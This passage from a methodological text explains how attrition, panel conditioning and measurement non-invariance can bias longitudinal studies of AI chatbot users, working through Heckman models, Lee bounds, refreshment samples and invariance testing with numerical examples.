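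The people who returned differed from those who did not, sometimes in unexpected ways, even though giving up paid surveys seems to have little to do with chatbots. Holding the other recorded characteristics constant, someone whose well-being was one standard deviation above average had 27% lower odds of returning than someone with average well-being, and someone who used the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively than average had 37% lower odds than an average user. About 47% of single people returned, compared with 30% of those in relationships, and about 40% of women returned, compared with 32% of men.

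By contrast, the players who left the seven-game study were less satisfied with life. Researchers cannot assume that attrition always removes unhappy people.

Much of the apparent decline in well-being in the Character.AI sample comes from happier people dropping out. The average across the six well-being questions was about 4.79 out of seven at the first wave and 4.40 at the second, a difference of 0.38 points. The first average covers all 1,182 people, while the second covers only the 439 who returned.

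By a rough calculation, attrition could explain roughly two-thirds of the apparent decline in average well-being. The estimated link between well-being and returning implies that returners began about 0.32 standard deviations below those who left. Since those who left made up 63% of the sample, returners began about 0.63 × 0.32 = 0.20 standard deviations below the full sample's average. One standard deviation on this scale is about 1.3 points, so the average would have fallen by about 0.26 points even if nobody's well-being had changed.

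The calculation assumes roughly bell-shaped scores and allows for well-being only after adjusting for other characteristics, so the true share could be larger or smaller. Directly comparing the 439 people's own two scores would give the true share. The study's conclusions about chatbots do not depend on the raw averages, because its models adjust for each person's earlier well-being.

They also include a *Heckman selection model*, named after the economist James Heckman, which tries to correct for unrecorded reasons for leaving. It has one equation for whether a person returns and another for the outcome:

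$$R_i=1\ \text{if}\ z_i\gamma+v_i>0$$

$$y_i=x_i\beta+e_i$$

Here $z_i$ and $x_i$ are recorded characteristics, while $v_i$ and $e_i$ stand for everything unrecorded. If $v_i$ and $e_i$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the average outcome among people who return is

$$E[y_i\mid R_i=1]=x_i\beta+\rho\sigma\lambda_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\phi(z_i\gamma)}{\Phi(z_i\gamma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $e_i$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The term $\lambda_i$ is large for people who returned although the model gave them little chance of doing so. Something unrecorded must have brought them back. If such people also turn out lonelier than their records predict, the model infers that this unrecorded factor goes with loneliness, and that the people who stayed away are less lonely than their records suggest.

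This approach can work when answers are missing not at random, but it relies on strong assumptions. The unrecorded influences must follow a joint normal distribution. In practice, the model also needs a characteristic that affects whether people return but is not otherwise connected with the outcome. In *Living with AI Companions*, the best candidate is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific. It was the strongest predictor of returning, with the odds doubling for each standard deviation increase, and it does not appear in the equations for well-being. However, people who complete many paid surveys may be short of money or often be home alone, and either could affect their well-being. The corrected result is therefore worth reporting alongside the uncorrected one, but it cannot show that attrition did not bias the findings.

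Attrition could also have created some of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. If people who were both happy and using chatbots heavily at the second wave were especially unlikely to answer, the heavy users who did answer would be unhappier than heavy users in general. This would create a false correlation between use and unhappiness. If second-wave scores affected whether people returned as strongly as first-wave scores did, that correlation would be no stronger than about −0.03. The study's estimate for intensity of use was −0.08, so attrition of this strength could explain only part of the link.

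### The trial that lost its control group faster

In a randomised trial, attrition can make the groups no longer comparable. Analysing people in the groups they were assigned to does not fix this if some of them never answer the final survey.

Zhao and colleagues gave their control group one day without AI, partly to keep dropout rates similar in the two groups. But 85.9% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI finished (263 of 306), compared with 74.3% of controls (237 of 319). The two-week group could earn a far larger bonus, which is a likely reason for the difference. The shares who completed the follow-up survey two weeks later were 76% and 66%.

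Zhao and colleagues used full-information maximum likelihood for the main analysis and checked it with inverse-probability weights. The two methods gave similar results, which suggests that the result does not depend on the details of either model. But both methods assume that answers are missing at random. If controls who had become less lonely were more likely to leave, both would be wrong in the same direction.

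*Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee, avoid that assumption. They require instead that assignment affects whether people finish in only one direction. In this trial, anyone who would have finished as a control must also have finished if assigned to the 14-day group. The 14-day finishers then consist of people who would have finished either way and people who finished only because of their assignment. The share in the latter group is

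$$\frac{0.859-0.743}{0.859}\approx0.136$$

or about 36 of the 263. Nobody knows which 36, so researchers consider the two extremes. They remove the 36 loneliest people from the 14-day group and compare the rest with the controls, then put them back and remove the 36 least lonely. The true effect on people who would have finished either way must lie between the two results, apart from sampling error.

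The published counts are enough to calculate rough bounds. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.6% of people from one end shifts the average by 0.25 standard deviations. The estimated effect was −0.10, so the bounds run from about −0.35 to +0.15. Accounting for people's starting scores could narrow them. If those scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the final scores, the bounds would run from about −0.25 to +0.05, which still includes zero.

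Lee bounds are deliberately pessimistic. The true effect would be +0.15 only if the people who finished solely because of their assignment were all the least lonely members of their group, which is hard to believe. The bounds also assume that assignment affects dropout in only one direction, which is open to doubt. The bonus probably kept many people in the 14-day group from leaving, but a few others who would have finished as controls may have quit because they missed ChatGPT.

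A *sensitivity analysis* asks how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. Let $\delta_T$ and $\delta_C$ be how much lonelier the missing people in the 14-day group and the control group were than similar people who finished, in standard deviations. The effect on everyone is then roughly

$$-0.099+0.141\,\delta_T-0.257\,\delta_C$$

where 0.141 and 0.257 are the shares missing from each group. If the missing people differed from finishers by the same amount in both groups, they would have to be 0.85 standard deviations *less* lonely than similar finishers to cancel the effect, which seems implausible. If only the missing controls differed, 0.39 would be enough.

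Statistical significance is much more fragile. If the missing controls were just 0.04 standard deviations less lonely than assumed, the plausible range would include zero. The trial gives reasonable evidence that stopping AI use reduced loneliness among its participants, but the p-value of 0.028 makes that evidence look stronger than it is. These figures are approximate because the main analysis also used earlier survey answers from some of the missing people.

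A sensitivity analysis needs a believable range for $\delta$, and researchers should choose it before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick a range just narrow enough to protect their conclusion. In the example of the 1,000 users, the 600 who did not return had an average change of −0.50, so $\delta$ was −0.25. Researchers who had considered values from −0.5 to 0.5 would have reported a range from −0.55 to +0.05, which is wide but includes the true average change for all 1,000 users.

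### Keeping people and finding them again

No correction for missing answers works as well as collecting them. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began following American families in 1968, had lost about half of its original members by 1989. John Fitzgerald, Peter Gottschalk and Robert Moffitt reported in 1998 that the losses were concentrated among poorer people and those with unstable earnings and marriages. But they found no strong evidence that attrition had seriously distorted the sample, partly because many of those differences faded with time. A panel can therefore remain useful after heavy losses, but researchers studying AI have particular reason to worry about losing people whose lives are unstable, since a lost job or a break-up may also change how they use a chatbot.

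The Character.AI panel shows that keeping participants reachable can matter more than persuading them to take part. The researchers paid $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, and almost everyone they could still reach took part. A larger payment would not have brought back the 704 people who had left Prolific. In line with Prolific's policies, the researchers had collected no identifying information, so they could not email or phone these people. A year-long study should recruit people in a way that allows at least two means of contact, and ask them to confirm their contact details at each wave.

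Experiments with household surveys have generally found that a small sum sent with the invitation raises response more than the same sum promised on completion. In a trial, researchers should pay all groups equally for answering surveys and keep any reward for following instructions separate. They could also give the control group a task that earns a similar bonus, so that its members have as much reason to stay as other participants.

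People who miss a wave should still receive the next invitation. Someone who skips May but answers in September still provides September data, and the September survey can include a few questions about the months in between. People who refuse a half-hour questionnaire may agree to answer two questions by text message.

The most useful step is often to spend the remaining money on a random sample of the people who left. Suppose the researchers choose 60 of the 600 missing users by lot, telephone them, visit if necessary and offer each £100. If all 60 answer, their average change should be close to −0.50. Combining them with the 400 who returned gives

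$$0.4\times(-0.25)+0.6\times(-0.50)=-0.40$$

This recovers the true average without any assumption about why people left. With 60 people, it adds about 0.04 points of sampling error. If only 30 of the 60 answer, some bias may remain, but researchers will at least know whether the hardest-to-reach people look very different. Recruiting 600 new users instead would restore the panel's size but provide no information about the people who left.

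### Leaving the study and leaving the product

A person who stops answering surveys is lost to attrition, even if they continue to use the AI. Stopping use of the AI while continuing to answer surveys is an outcome, often an important one, rather than attrition.

In the Character.AI panel, 331 people returned to the study and still used chatbots, and 108 returned but had stopped. The other 743 did not return, so it is unknown whether they stopped. Heavier users were less likely to return to the study but more likely to keep using chatbots, with the odds of continuing almost doubling for each standard deviation of earlier use. The share who stopped may therefore be lower among the missing people than the quarter found among those who returned.

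*Living with AI Companions* recorded the 108 people's later use as zero and kept them in the main analysis. That is right for hours of use, since zero is the true value. It would not work for a question such as "How much do you trust the chatbot's answers this week?", because someone who has stopped using the chatbot has no answers from that week to judge. A zero would wrongly imply deep distrust, and treating the response as missing might lead researchers to estimate a value that does not exist. Researchers can instead report the share who left alongside the average trust among those who stayed, and compare well-being, skills and relationships across everyone, including those who left.

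If a study leaves out people who stop using a product, the remaining users can seem to learn over time. This may explain some of the 5-point gap in success between newer and longer-term Claude users. According to PPC Land, Anthropic used conversations from a single week in February 2026, so the sample excluded anyone who had already stopped using Claude.

Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, for an average of 65%, and nobody improves. After six months, 30 of the more successful users remain but only 10 of the less successful ones. Those 40 people succeed in 70% of their conversations, 5 points above the average for new users, only because more of the less successful users left. Real users probably do learn something. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare each person's early conversations with their later ones and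 count separately how many people left.

Usage records do not show whether someone left because their life had improved or got worse, so researchers should ask people who quit why they left, whether they now use another AI, and what they do with the time they used to spend on it. They should send these questions by email or text, since an invitation inside the app reaches only people who still open it.

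## How repeated questioning changes answers

Even a panel that loses nobody can mislead if earlier waves affect people's later answers. This panel conditioning takes several quite different forms.

Asking people every month how many hours they spend with a chatbot may change their behaviour. For example, a user who is shocked by her total may cut down. Repeated questioning can also change what people report while their actual use stays the same. One user may report fewer hours because he has learned that anyone who reports over ten gets a page of extra questions. Another may come to trust the researchers and admit to late-night conversations she left out in January. Repeated skill tests also produce a *practice effect*, the improvement people show simply because they have taken a test before.

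An analyst could mistake any of these for a trend among chatbot users in general. Even the case of the woman who really cut down is not evidence about users who weren't surveyed.

### Surveys that get people to vote

Voting is a good way to test whether questioning people changes their actual behaviour, because official records show who voted. In an early experiment by Robert Kraut and J. B. McConahay in 1973, an interview about voting more than doubled people's chances of turning out, according to Halpern-Manners's doctoral thesis, *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (2013).

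Later results are more modest and less consistent. Swedish election researchers have long interviewed a random half of their sample before the vote and the other half afterwards. *Does Survey Participation Increase Voter Turnout?* (Persson, 2014) combined 14 of these studies, from 1960 to 2010, and found that people interviewed beforehand were more likely to vote. The effect was larger among people who seldom voted, and was sometimes still detectable several years later. But Mann's *Unintentional voter mobilization* found no significant effect in three large field experiments during the 2002 American elections.

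Jackman and Spahn (2018), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, separated changed behaviour from false reports. The election study's face-to-face interviews in 2012 overstated turnout by at least 13 percentage points. They attribute six points to people who wrongly said they had voted, four to voters being more willing than non-voters to take part, and three to people who voted because of the survey. Talking politics with an interviewer in person may well change behaviour more than a short poll does, which could explain some of the disagreement between studies.

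### Unemployment after the first interview

The US government's Current Population Survey interviews households up to eight times about work. Halpern-Manners reports that people answering for the first time have an unemployment rate about three-quarters of a percentage point higher than similar people who have answered before. This gap is large, since *Measuring labor force participation* reports that the rate among first-time respondents averaged 6.6% between July 2001 and February 2020. Experienced respondents more often say they are not in the labour force, which takes them out of the unemployment rate. Some may have learned that this answer shortens the interview.

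Conditioning may not account for the whole gap, since people who are out of work may be more or less willing than others to be interviewed again. Researchers also haven't found a similar effect in every survey that asks about work. Still, Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in a review also titled *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argue that social scientists should worry more about conditioning.

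Halpern-Manners then looked for it across 297 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The comparison covered the answers that 1,581 newcomers and 1,536 people on their second interview gave in 2008. By chance alone, about 15 questions should have shown a significant difference, and 35 did. After a correction for the number of tests, ten remained. Some of the larger differences, with one knowledge question, were:

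| Answer in 2008 | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Refused to state their income | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Called public assistance for Black Americans "about right" | 43.6% | 53.5% |
| Were divorced or widowed | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| Answered a question about radioactivity correctly | 79.4% | 84.8% |

The refusals suggest that people grow more trusting. The radioactivity result looks like a practice effect, but it was not significant after the correction. The figures on divorce and widowhood are a reason for caution about the method, since an interview in 2006 is unlikely to have changed many people's marital status. People may have become more open about their circumstances, or the two groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to earlier interviews.

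### How long the effect lasts

A randomised experiment in the same thesis gives cleaner evidence. Halpern-Manners asked 7,654 members of an American online panel two questions, chosen at random from four: whether they had ever been arrested, used marijuana, stolen something worth under $50 or driven under the influence of alcohol. They were to answer all four either a month or a year later.

After a month, people who had already answered the drink-driving question were 5.6 percentage points more likely to say yes than people who had not. For theft the difference was 4.5 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Earlier questions about arrests and marijuana had no clear effect. Halpern-Manners suggests that people remember an arrest at once, but a question about petty theft may set them thinking after the survey is over. After a year, there was no difference on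 any of the four questions.

A panel study of AI users could easily produce the same pattern. If researchers asked participants every month whether they had ever regretted following a chatbot's advice, the share saying yes might rise between the first and second waves merely because the first wave had prompted people to search their memories.

Experienced survey-takers may react less to repeated questioning. The participants had belonged to the online panel for more than three years on average. Among the 404 people in the one-month group who had joined within the previous six months, the differences were much larger, at 17.5 points for drink-driving and 11 for theft. These estimates are rough because the subgroup is small, but they suggest that AI users new to surveys could react more strongly than experienced panel members.

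Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) reports a test on the centre's online panel, whose members it recruits by random sampling. After a survey about news in November 2019, the centre randomly selected 1,000 members to receive no more questions on the subject for 11 months and invited the other 10,855 to six more news surveys. In August 2020, 57% of the first group said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 50% of the second group.

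Pew Research Center concludes that conditioning adds little error to its estimates. It thinks the lower figure for interest in the news is probably more accurate, because people tend to exaggerate their interest until they trust the researchers. That is plausible, but Pew had no record of what people actually read or watched. If Pew is right, researchers following these people over time could mistake the seven-point drop for a loss of interest in current affairs.

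Repeated questioning hardly changes some answers. In 20 comparisons of party identification between newer and longer-standing members, the centre found no significant differences. Halpern-Manners reads earlier research as showing that conditioning usually appears when surveys are a month or less apart, with mixed results for gaps of between a month and a year. Few researchers have looked for it over longer gaps. The General Social Survey interviews people two years apart, and over that time the effect of trusting the interviewers may last longer than the effect of being reminded of a topic. In an AI panel, conditioning is most worrying for daily questions about dependence and hardly a concern for yearly questions about something settled, such as the user's native language.

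Conditioning can also distort comparisons between groups of users. In Pew Research Center's experiment, joining the panel seemed to make people over 50, but not people under 50, report following current affairs less often. Pew cautions that this does not establish a difference between the age groups, because they differed in size. If the difference were real, the reported gap between young and old would change even if neither group's habits did.

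### Telling conditioning from dropout

Researchers can test whether repeated questioning changes answers by comparing long-standing panel members with a refreshment sample, whose members have never answered the questions. Differences between the groups may also reflect dropout, because the long-standing members are the people who stayed. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) calculates how little this comparison can establish without assumptions about who left.

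Suppose 80% of a panel remains and well-being follows a bell curve. Even if the surveys had changed nobody, those who stayed would average 0.35 standard deviations below newcomers if the happiest fifth had left, and 0.35 above if the unhappiest fifth had left. Comparing those who stayed with newcomers therefore leaves a range of possible conditioning effects 0.70 standard deviations wide. By the same calculation, the range is about two standard deviations wide for a panel that keeps 37% of its members, as the Character.AI panel did.

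Halpern-Manners tried to avoid this problem in the General Social Survey by including only people who completed at least two interviews. The experienced group had joined in 2006 and returned in 2008, while the newcomers joined in 2008 and returned in 2010. This makes the groups more alike, but the comparison can still be biased. Suppose people refuse a second interview when they are having a bad year. Someone who joined in 2006 and had a bad 2008 would be excluded, while someone who joined in 2008, had the same bad year and felt better by 2010 would be included. The experienced group would then look happier in 2008 for reasons unrelated to conditioning.

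The effects of repeated questioning are even harder to detect in a panel with no newcomers to compare. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which followed Austrian voters for up to 23 waves, had no separate samples, so it tested whether people who had completed more waves gave more careless answers. But people who complete 23 surveys may have been unusually careful from the start.

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose a monthly panel asks people how much they rely on chatbots, on a scale from 1 to 5. After the first wave, the researchers randomly choose some members to answer questions about sleep instead until the twelfth wave. Everyone then answers the chatbot questions, including a refreshment sample:

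| Group at the twelfth wave | Earlier waves with chatbot questions | Average reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 0 | 3.0 |
| Members who skipped the questions | 1 | 2.9 |
| Members who always answered them | 11 | 2.7 |

Members who always answered score 0.3 below the newcomers. The difference splits into two parts:

$$2.7-3.0=(2.7-2.9)+(2.9-3.0)=-0.2-0.1$$

The researchers chose at random who skipped the questions, so the 0.2 difference estimates the effect of conditioning. The other 0.1 may reflect selective dropout, differences in how the researchers recruited the newcomers, or a lasting effect of the first survey, which both groups of long-standing members answered. If the panel's average at the first wave had also been 3.0, a company without the other two groups for comparison might have reported that its users were becoming less reliant on chatbots.

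The split is imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of one point, conditioning could plausibly account for 0.08 to 0.32 points, and the remainder for −0.02 to 0.22. The split is also valid only if skipping questions doesn't affect who stays in the study, so the researchers ask the people who skip them about sleep instead of leaving them alone for ten months.

Researchers can instead randomly vary which questions each person gets early on, as Halpern-Manners did. Everyone then answers a survey of the same length, and people who haven't yet seen a given question can be compared with those who have. Either design measures only the effect of the questions that vary. If belonging to a panel itself makes people more thoughtful about technology, neither design will detect it, because every member will be affected.

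It is harder to learn whether conditioning builds up or levels off. Okubo shows that researchers cannot determine this without further assumptions if their panel adds newcomers at regular intervals, such as every four waves. Adding one group off that schedule, and following it for long enough, can help.

### Questions and trackers in AI studies

Questioning in AI trials is often far more intensive than in the surveys above. In the two-week trial of giving up AI assistants, Zhao and colleagues gave both groups 11 short daily surveys in addition to the longer surveys and the browser extension. Someone who reports every day how many people they have met may start arranging to meet more people.

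Two weeks after the trial, both groups reported less problematic AI use than at the start. The repeated questioning may have made people reconsider their habits. But even the control group had spent a day without AI, some people may have joined during a period of unusually heavy use, and the people with the worst problems may have dropped out. A third group that answered only the first and last surveys, without the extension, would have helped separate these explanations.

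Because both groups answered the same surveys, any effect that the questions had on everyone cancels out when researchers compare them. An effect that depends on whether people have given up AI does not. Let $\tau$ be the effect of giving up AI when nobody asks any questions, $\kappa$ the effect of the questions on people who keep using it, and $\iota$ the extra effect of combining the two. The trial then estimates

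$$(\tau+\kappa+\iota)-\kappa=\tau+\iota$$

Suppose a daily question about socialising prompts people who have given up AI to ring a friend, because they have time to fill. People who still have their assistant ignore the question. If giving up AI alone changes loneliness by $\tau = -0.06$ standard deviations, and the questions add $\iota = -0.04$ among people who gave it up, the trial's estimate is −0.10. That is the correct effect of giving up AI while answering daily questions, but it overstates the effect of giving up AI alone.

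To estimate $\iota$, researchers need four groups: people with AI and people without it, each split into those asked many questions and those asked few. This is called a *Solomon four-group design*. Detecting $\iota$ takes about four times as many people as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size, so a small trial cannot do it well.

None of the AI trials described earlier varied only the questioning. In the sycophancy and steering research, people who answered fewer questions also talked to the chatbot far less or not at all. These trials can't show how much the questions alone changed people's use of AI or their feelings about it.

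Repeated interviews can also change participants' answers. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports on yearly interviews about AI with museum staff, starting with 23 people in 2023 and ending with 19 in 2026. The study acknowledges that the interviews may have led participants to pay more attention to AI or to present a neat story of personal growth. Resistance to AI seemed to soften, but the panel had also lost both of its collection researchers, one of whom had been strongly opposed. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the softening came from the interviews and how much from the loss of participants.

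AI companies could run a version of the Swedish election test quite cheaply. They could randomly choose which users to invite to a survey about dependence, then compare the later usage records of everyone they invited with those of everyone they didn't. The comparison must include people who ignored the invitation. If 20% of those invited answered, and answering made them use the product 5% less, average use in the invited group would fall by only 1%. A company with millions of users could detect that change, but the test would not show whether repeated questioning changes people's answers about loneliness.

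Independent researchers can use ChatGPT histories that participants agree to share, because these cover the weeks before tracking began. A sudden drop in use when tracking starts would suggest that participants behave differently because they are being watched. Randomly varying the start date between participants would help rule out a holiday or a new model as the cause.

Repeating a skill test can hide a loss of skill, because people may do better on a test they have seen before. If a year of relying on AI lowers bookkeepers' scores on a test of finding errors in accounts by four points, but having seen the test before raises them by four, their scores will stay level. A comparison group that takes the same tests would reveal the loss, provided that practice helps both groups equally. It may not, because bookkeepers with an AI can ask it afterwards to explain the questions they got wrong.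 Researchers should therefore use several equally difficult versions of the test in random order, and have a randomly chosen part of each group take it only at the end.

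## Whether a question means the same at each wave and to each group

Suppose a bookkeeper strongly agrees in January with the statement "I am good at my work". In March her firm installs an assistant that reconciles accounts in seconds, and in July she agrees only slightly. She may have become worse at her job, or she may be as good as ever but now be comparing herself with the assistant.

A scale has *measurement invariance* if it relates to the thing it measures in the same way at every wave and in every group. Without it, differences in how people answer the questions can look like a decline, or a gap between groups, in the thing being measured.

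### From a trait to an answer

Testing for invariance requires a model of how people arrive at their answers. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, write the usual one as

$$Y_{ijk}=\nu_{jk}+\lambda_{jk}\,\eta_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

for person $i$, question (or *item*) $j$ and group $k$. In a panel, $k$ can also stand for a wave. The trait $\eta$, such as confidence in one's work, is what researchers want to know but cannot observe directly. The *intercept* $\nu$ is the average answer of people whose trait is at zero, a point that researchers can set at the first wave's average. The *loading* $\lambda$ is how far the answer moves when the trait rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon$ is error.

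Suppose a scale has three items, each with an average of 4.0 in January and a loading of 1. By July, the intercept of "I am good at my work" has fallen by 0.3 because people now compare themselves with the assistant. Their confidence and their answers to the other two items have not changed. The scale's average still falls by 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1, about as much as felt capability fell among Claude users.

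If confidence had fallen by 0.1, all three items should have fallen by 0.1. Instead, one fell by 0.3 and the other two did not change, which suggests that confidence stayed the same and only that item's intercept fell. But the same figures would arise if confidence had fallen by 0.3 and something had raised the other two intercepts by 0.3. Researchers usually prefer the first explanation because it involves fewer changes, which is a reasonable basis for choosing it but doesn't prove it is correct.

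The problem is worse if the assistant lowers all three intercepts by 0.3. The averages are then the same as if confidence had fallen by 0.3, and no test that uses only these answers can distinguish the two cases.

### What each level of invariance permits

Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
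|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | No scores yet |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as hours of use |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the trait, as the model estimates them |
| Strict | The variance of the errors | Plain averages of people's ratings |

Many researchers stop at scalar invariance and then compare plain averages. Tse and colleagues show that this can mislead when people choose from a few fixed answers, as they do in most surveys. Suppose two groups rely on AI equally on average, and people say yes to a yes-or-no question only if they feel their reliance is well above average. If the second group's answers contain more error, more of its members will say yes by accident. With the threshold for yes at one standard deviation above the average, 16% of the first group would say yes, compared with 25%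 of the second if its underlying responses were spread 50% more widely. In some of the paper's simulations, unequal errors led to a false finding of a difference about 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Comparing individuals is harder still. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that two people from different groups can have the same score but different expected levels of the trait, even when scalar invariance holds. A company that used one cut-off score to identify users in trouble could therefore treat similar people differently.

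For a panel, however, one important comparison needs less than the table suggests. Suppose women's intercept on one of the three items is 0.3 below men's at every wave. The gap between men and women is then wrong by 0.1 at every wave, but the *change* in the gap is right, because the error cancels. If $b_{gt}$ is the average intercept in group $g$ at wave $t$, and the loadings are equal, the error in the change since the first wave is

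$$(b_{At}-b_{A1})-(b_{Bt}-b_{B1})$$

Differences in intercepts don't bias the estimated change in the gap between two groups if each group's intercepts stay the same between waves, or if both groups' intercepts move by the same amount. Researchers can then learn whether the gap is widening without knowing exactly how wide it is.

### Running the test

Researchers first fit the model to all waves or groups with few restrictions. They then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the error variances, and check at each step whether the fit gets much worse. When the same people answer at each wave, the model should also allow the errors on each item to correlate across waves, since someone who dislikes a phrase in March will probably still dislike it in September.

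A chi-square test of each step will pick up trivial differences if the sample is large enough. Most researchers therefore also use indices such as the *comparative fit index* (CFI):

$$\text{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2_M-df_M}{\chi^2_0-df_0}$$

Here $\chi^2_M$ is the model's misfit and $df_M$ its degrees of freedom, while the subscript 0 refers to a model in which the items are unrelated. Researchers usually want a CFI above 0.95 and accept the next level of invariance if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. A second index, the RMSEA, should be below about 0.06 and rise by no more than 0.015.

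A Spanish study shows how much can depend on these conventions. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and Gender Differences Among Spanish Emerging Adults*, Gomez-Baya, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Garcia-Moro (2026) gave 407 students a four-item scale of attitudes to AI. Men averaged 6.87 out of 10 and women 5.97. The scale passed the metric test but failed the scalar test. A chi-square test on the published figures shows a clear failure (p < 0.001), but the CFI falls by only 0.011, barely past the cut-off.

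Gomez-Baya and colleagues attribute women's apparently greater scepticism to measurement bias rather than a true difference, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Men scored higher on all four items, by between 0.59 points (expecting to use AI in future) and 1.23 points (believing it will improve their lives). The failed test shows that these gaps vary more than a single difference in attitude would explain. The true difference could be zero only if all four items were biased in the same direction.

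When one or two items fail, researchers often settle for *partial invariance*, letting the intercepts of those items differ and relying on the others to compare the groups. In the bookkeeping example, this correctly shows no change in confidence. It works less well when researchers don't know which items to trust. Assuming the four Spanish items have similar loadings, the estimated difference in attitude would be about 0.6 points if researchers trusted only the item on future use and about 1.2 if they trusted only the item on improving one's life.

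The cut-offs may be too lenient. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) found that studies reporting indices such as the CFI tended to claim higher levels of invariance. Fit is also a poor guide to how far a failure of invariance would distort a comparison. *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2025) instead judged the size of the differences, treating a standardised difference in intercepts as small from 0.25 and large from 0.75. This is more informative, but a small difference in intercepts can still matter when the effect under study is also small.

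With many groups, exact equality will almost certainly fail somewhere. A study that divides users by two genders, four age bands and six languages has 48 groups. The *alignment method* allows items to differ a little across groups, and finds the group averages that leave most items nearly equal and only a few clearly different. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* applies it to a depression questionnaire. Bayesian methods also allow small differences but treat large ones as unlikely. If many items differ substantially, neither approach can give a trustworthy comparison.

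### How questionnaires about AI have done

Psychologists seldom check any of this. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) found that researchers had tested only 4% of 929 comparisons for invariance. It also reports 174 new tests, of which only 26% reached the scalar level.

Scales about AI have had more attention than that, perhaps because they are new. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests over time. Its five items ask how confident people are that they can understand, learn and apply new AI technologies. The data include 20,173 sets of answers from 12 countries, but the test over time used only Finnish workers, 2,109 of whom answered in late summer 2024 and 1,680 about six months later. The CFI stayed at 0.994 at every level, so the scale passed even the strict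 test.

The 12-country comparison used a single round of surveys and gave weaker evidence that the questions meant the same in each country. The CFI fell by 0.009 at the scalar step, just inside the limit, and by 0.021 at the strict step. At the first step, the RMSEA was 0.109, above even the relaxed limit of 0.10 that Oksanen and colleagues adopted because of the number of groups. Total scores averaged 28.7 out of 35 in Brazil and 19.3 in Japan. A gap that large probably reflects some real difference in confidence, but its exact size is doubtful, especially since the Brazilian sample leaned towards people with more education and better access to technology.

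Despite the good Finnish result, the meaning of the items could still have changed between waves. All five begin with "I'm confident in my ability" and mention "new AI technologies", and in the international surveys answers to different items correlated at up to 0.88. If people came to picture something different when they read "new AI technologies", all five answers would probably move together, and the test would count this as a change in confidence.

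Other scales have produced mixed results:

| Scale | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking when using AI | Men and women | Passed all four levels |
| Attitudes to AI in work, healthcare and education | German adults by sex, age, education and employment | One notable difference in loadings, only small ones in intercepts |
| Attitudes to AI | Male and female Spanish students | Failed scalar |
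| Support for military AI | Nine countries | Passed metric, failed scalar when treated as one trait |

The first result comes from *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), the second from Gnambs and colleagues and the last from *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Scales tend to keep the same meaning better within a country than between countries, where translation and culture can also affect answers. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) makes a similar point about its own data. To compare graduates with school-leavers in one country, an item needs to work similarly only for those two groups, not in all 141 countries, though even this can fail, as it did with the Spanish students.

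### Do researchers ask too much?

Some methodologists think the field relies too heavily on these tests. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that comparisons can be meaningful without invariance. When items show different gaps between groups, they say, the right comparison is unavoidably ambiguous, and there is no reason to prefer partial invariance to the alternatives. Women in the Spanish study may really doubt that AI will improve their lives. That doubt is arguably part of their attitude to AI, so letting the item's intercept differ between groups removes some of the gap the study set out to measure.

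A separate dispute concerns surveys of values across cultures. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that failed invariance tests are often inconclusive and matter little. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the Welzel group's key arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. The Welzel group's rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, maintained that a test can fail merely because groups have very different averages on a scale with fixed ends.

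A scale's fixed ends can make a question fail the test even if it means the same to each group. If most Brazilians already choose 6 or 7 out of 7, for example, their answers have little room to rise. The failure is still a reason to distrust the averages, because the scale can no longer show differences among the most confident people.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that a failed test should not end the analysis. Researchers can report the gap between groups on each item and under several reasonable choices of trusted items. If group A falls behind group B on every item, the direction of the result does not depend on which items are trusted. The result could still be misleading if something has shifted all of one group's answers at once.

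### When people change their standards

Health researchers study this danger under the name *response shift*. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as an effect that occurs when a change in the measured thing does not fully explain the change in scores. The term dates from 1979, when Howard and colleagues studied training meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic afterwards, although they described the training as beneficial in interviews. Howard and colleagues suspected that the training had changed what participants counted as dogmatic.

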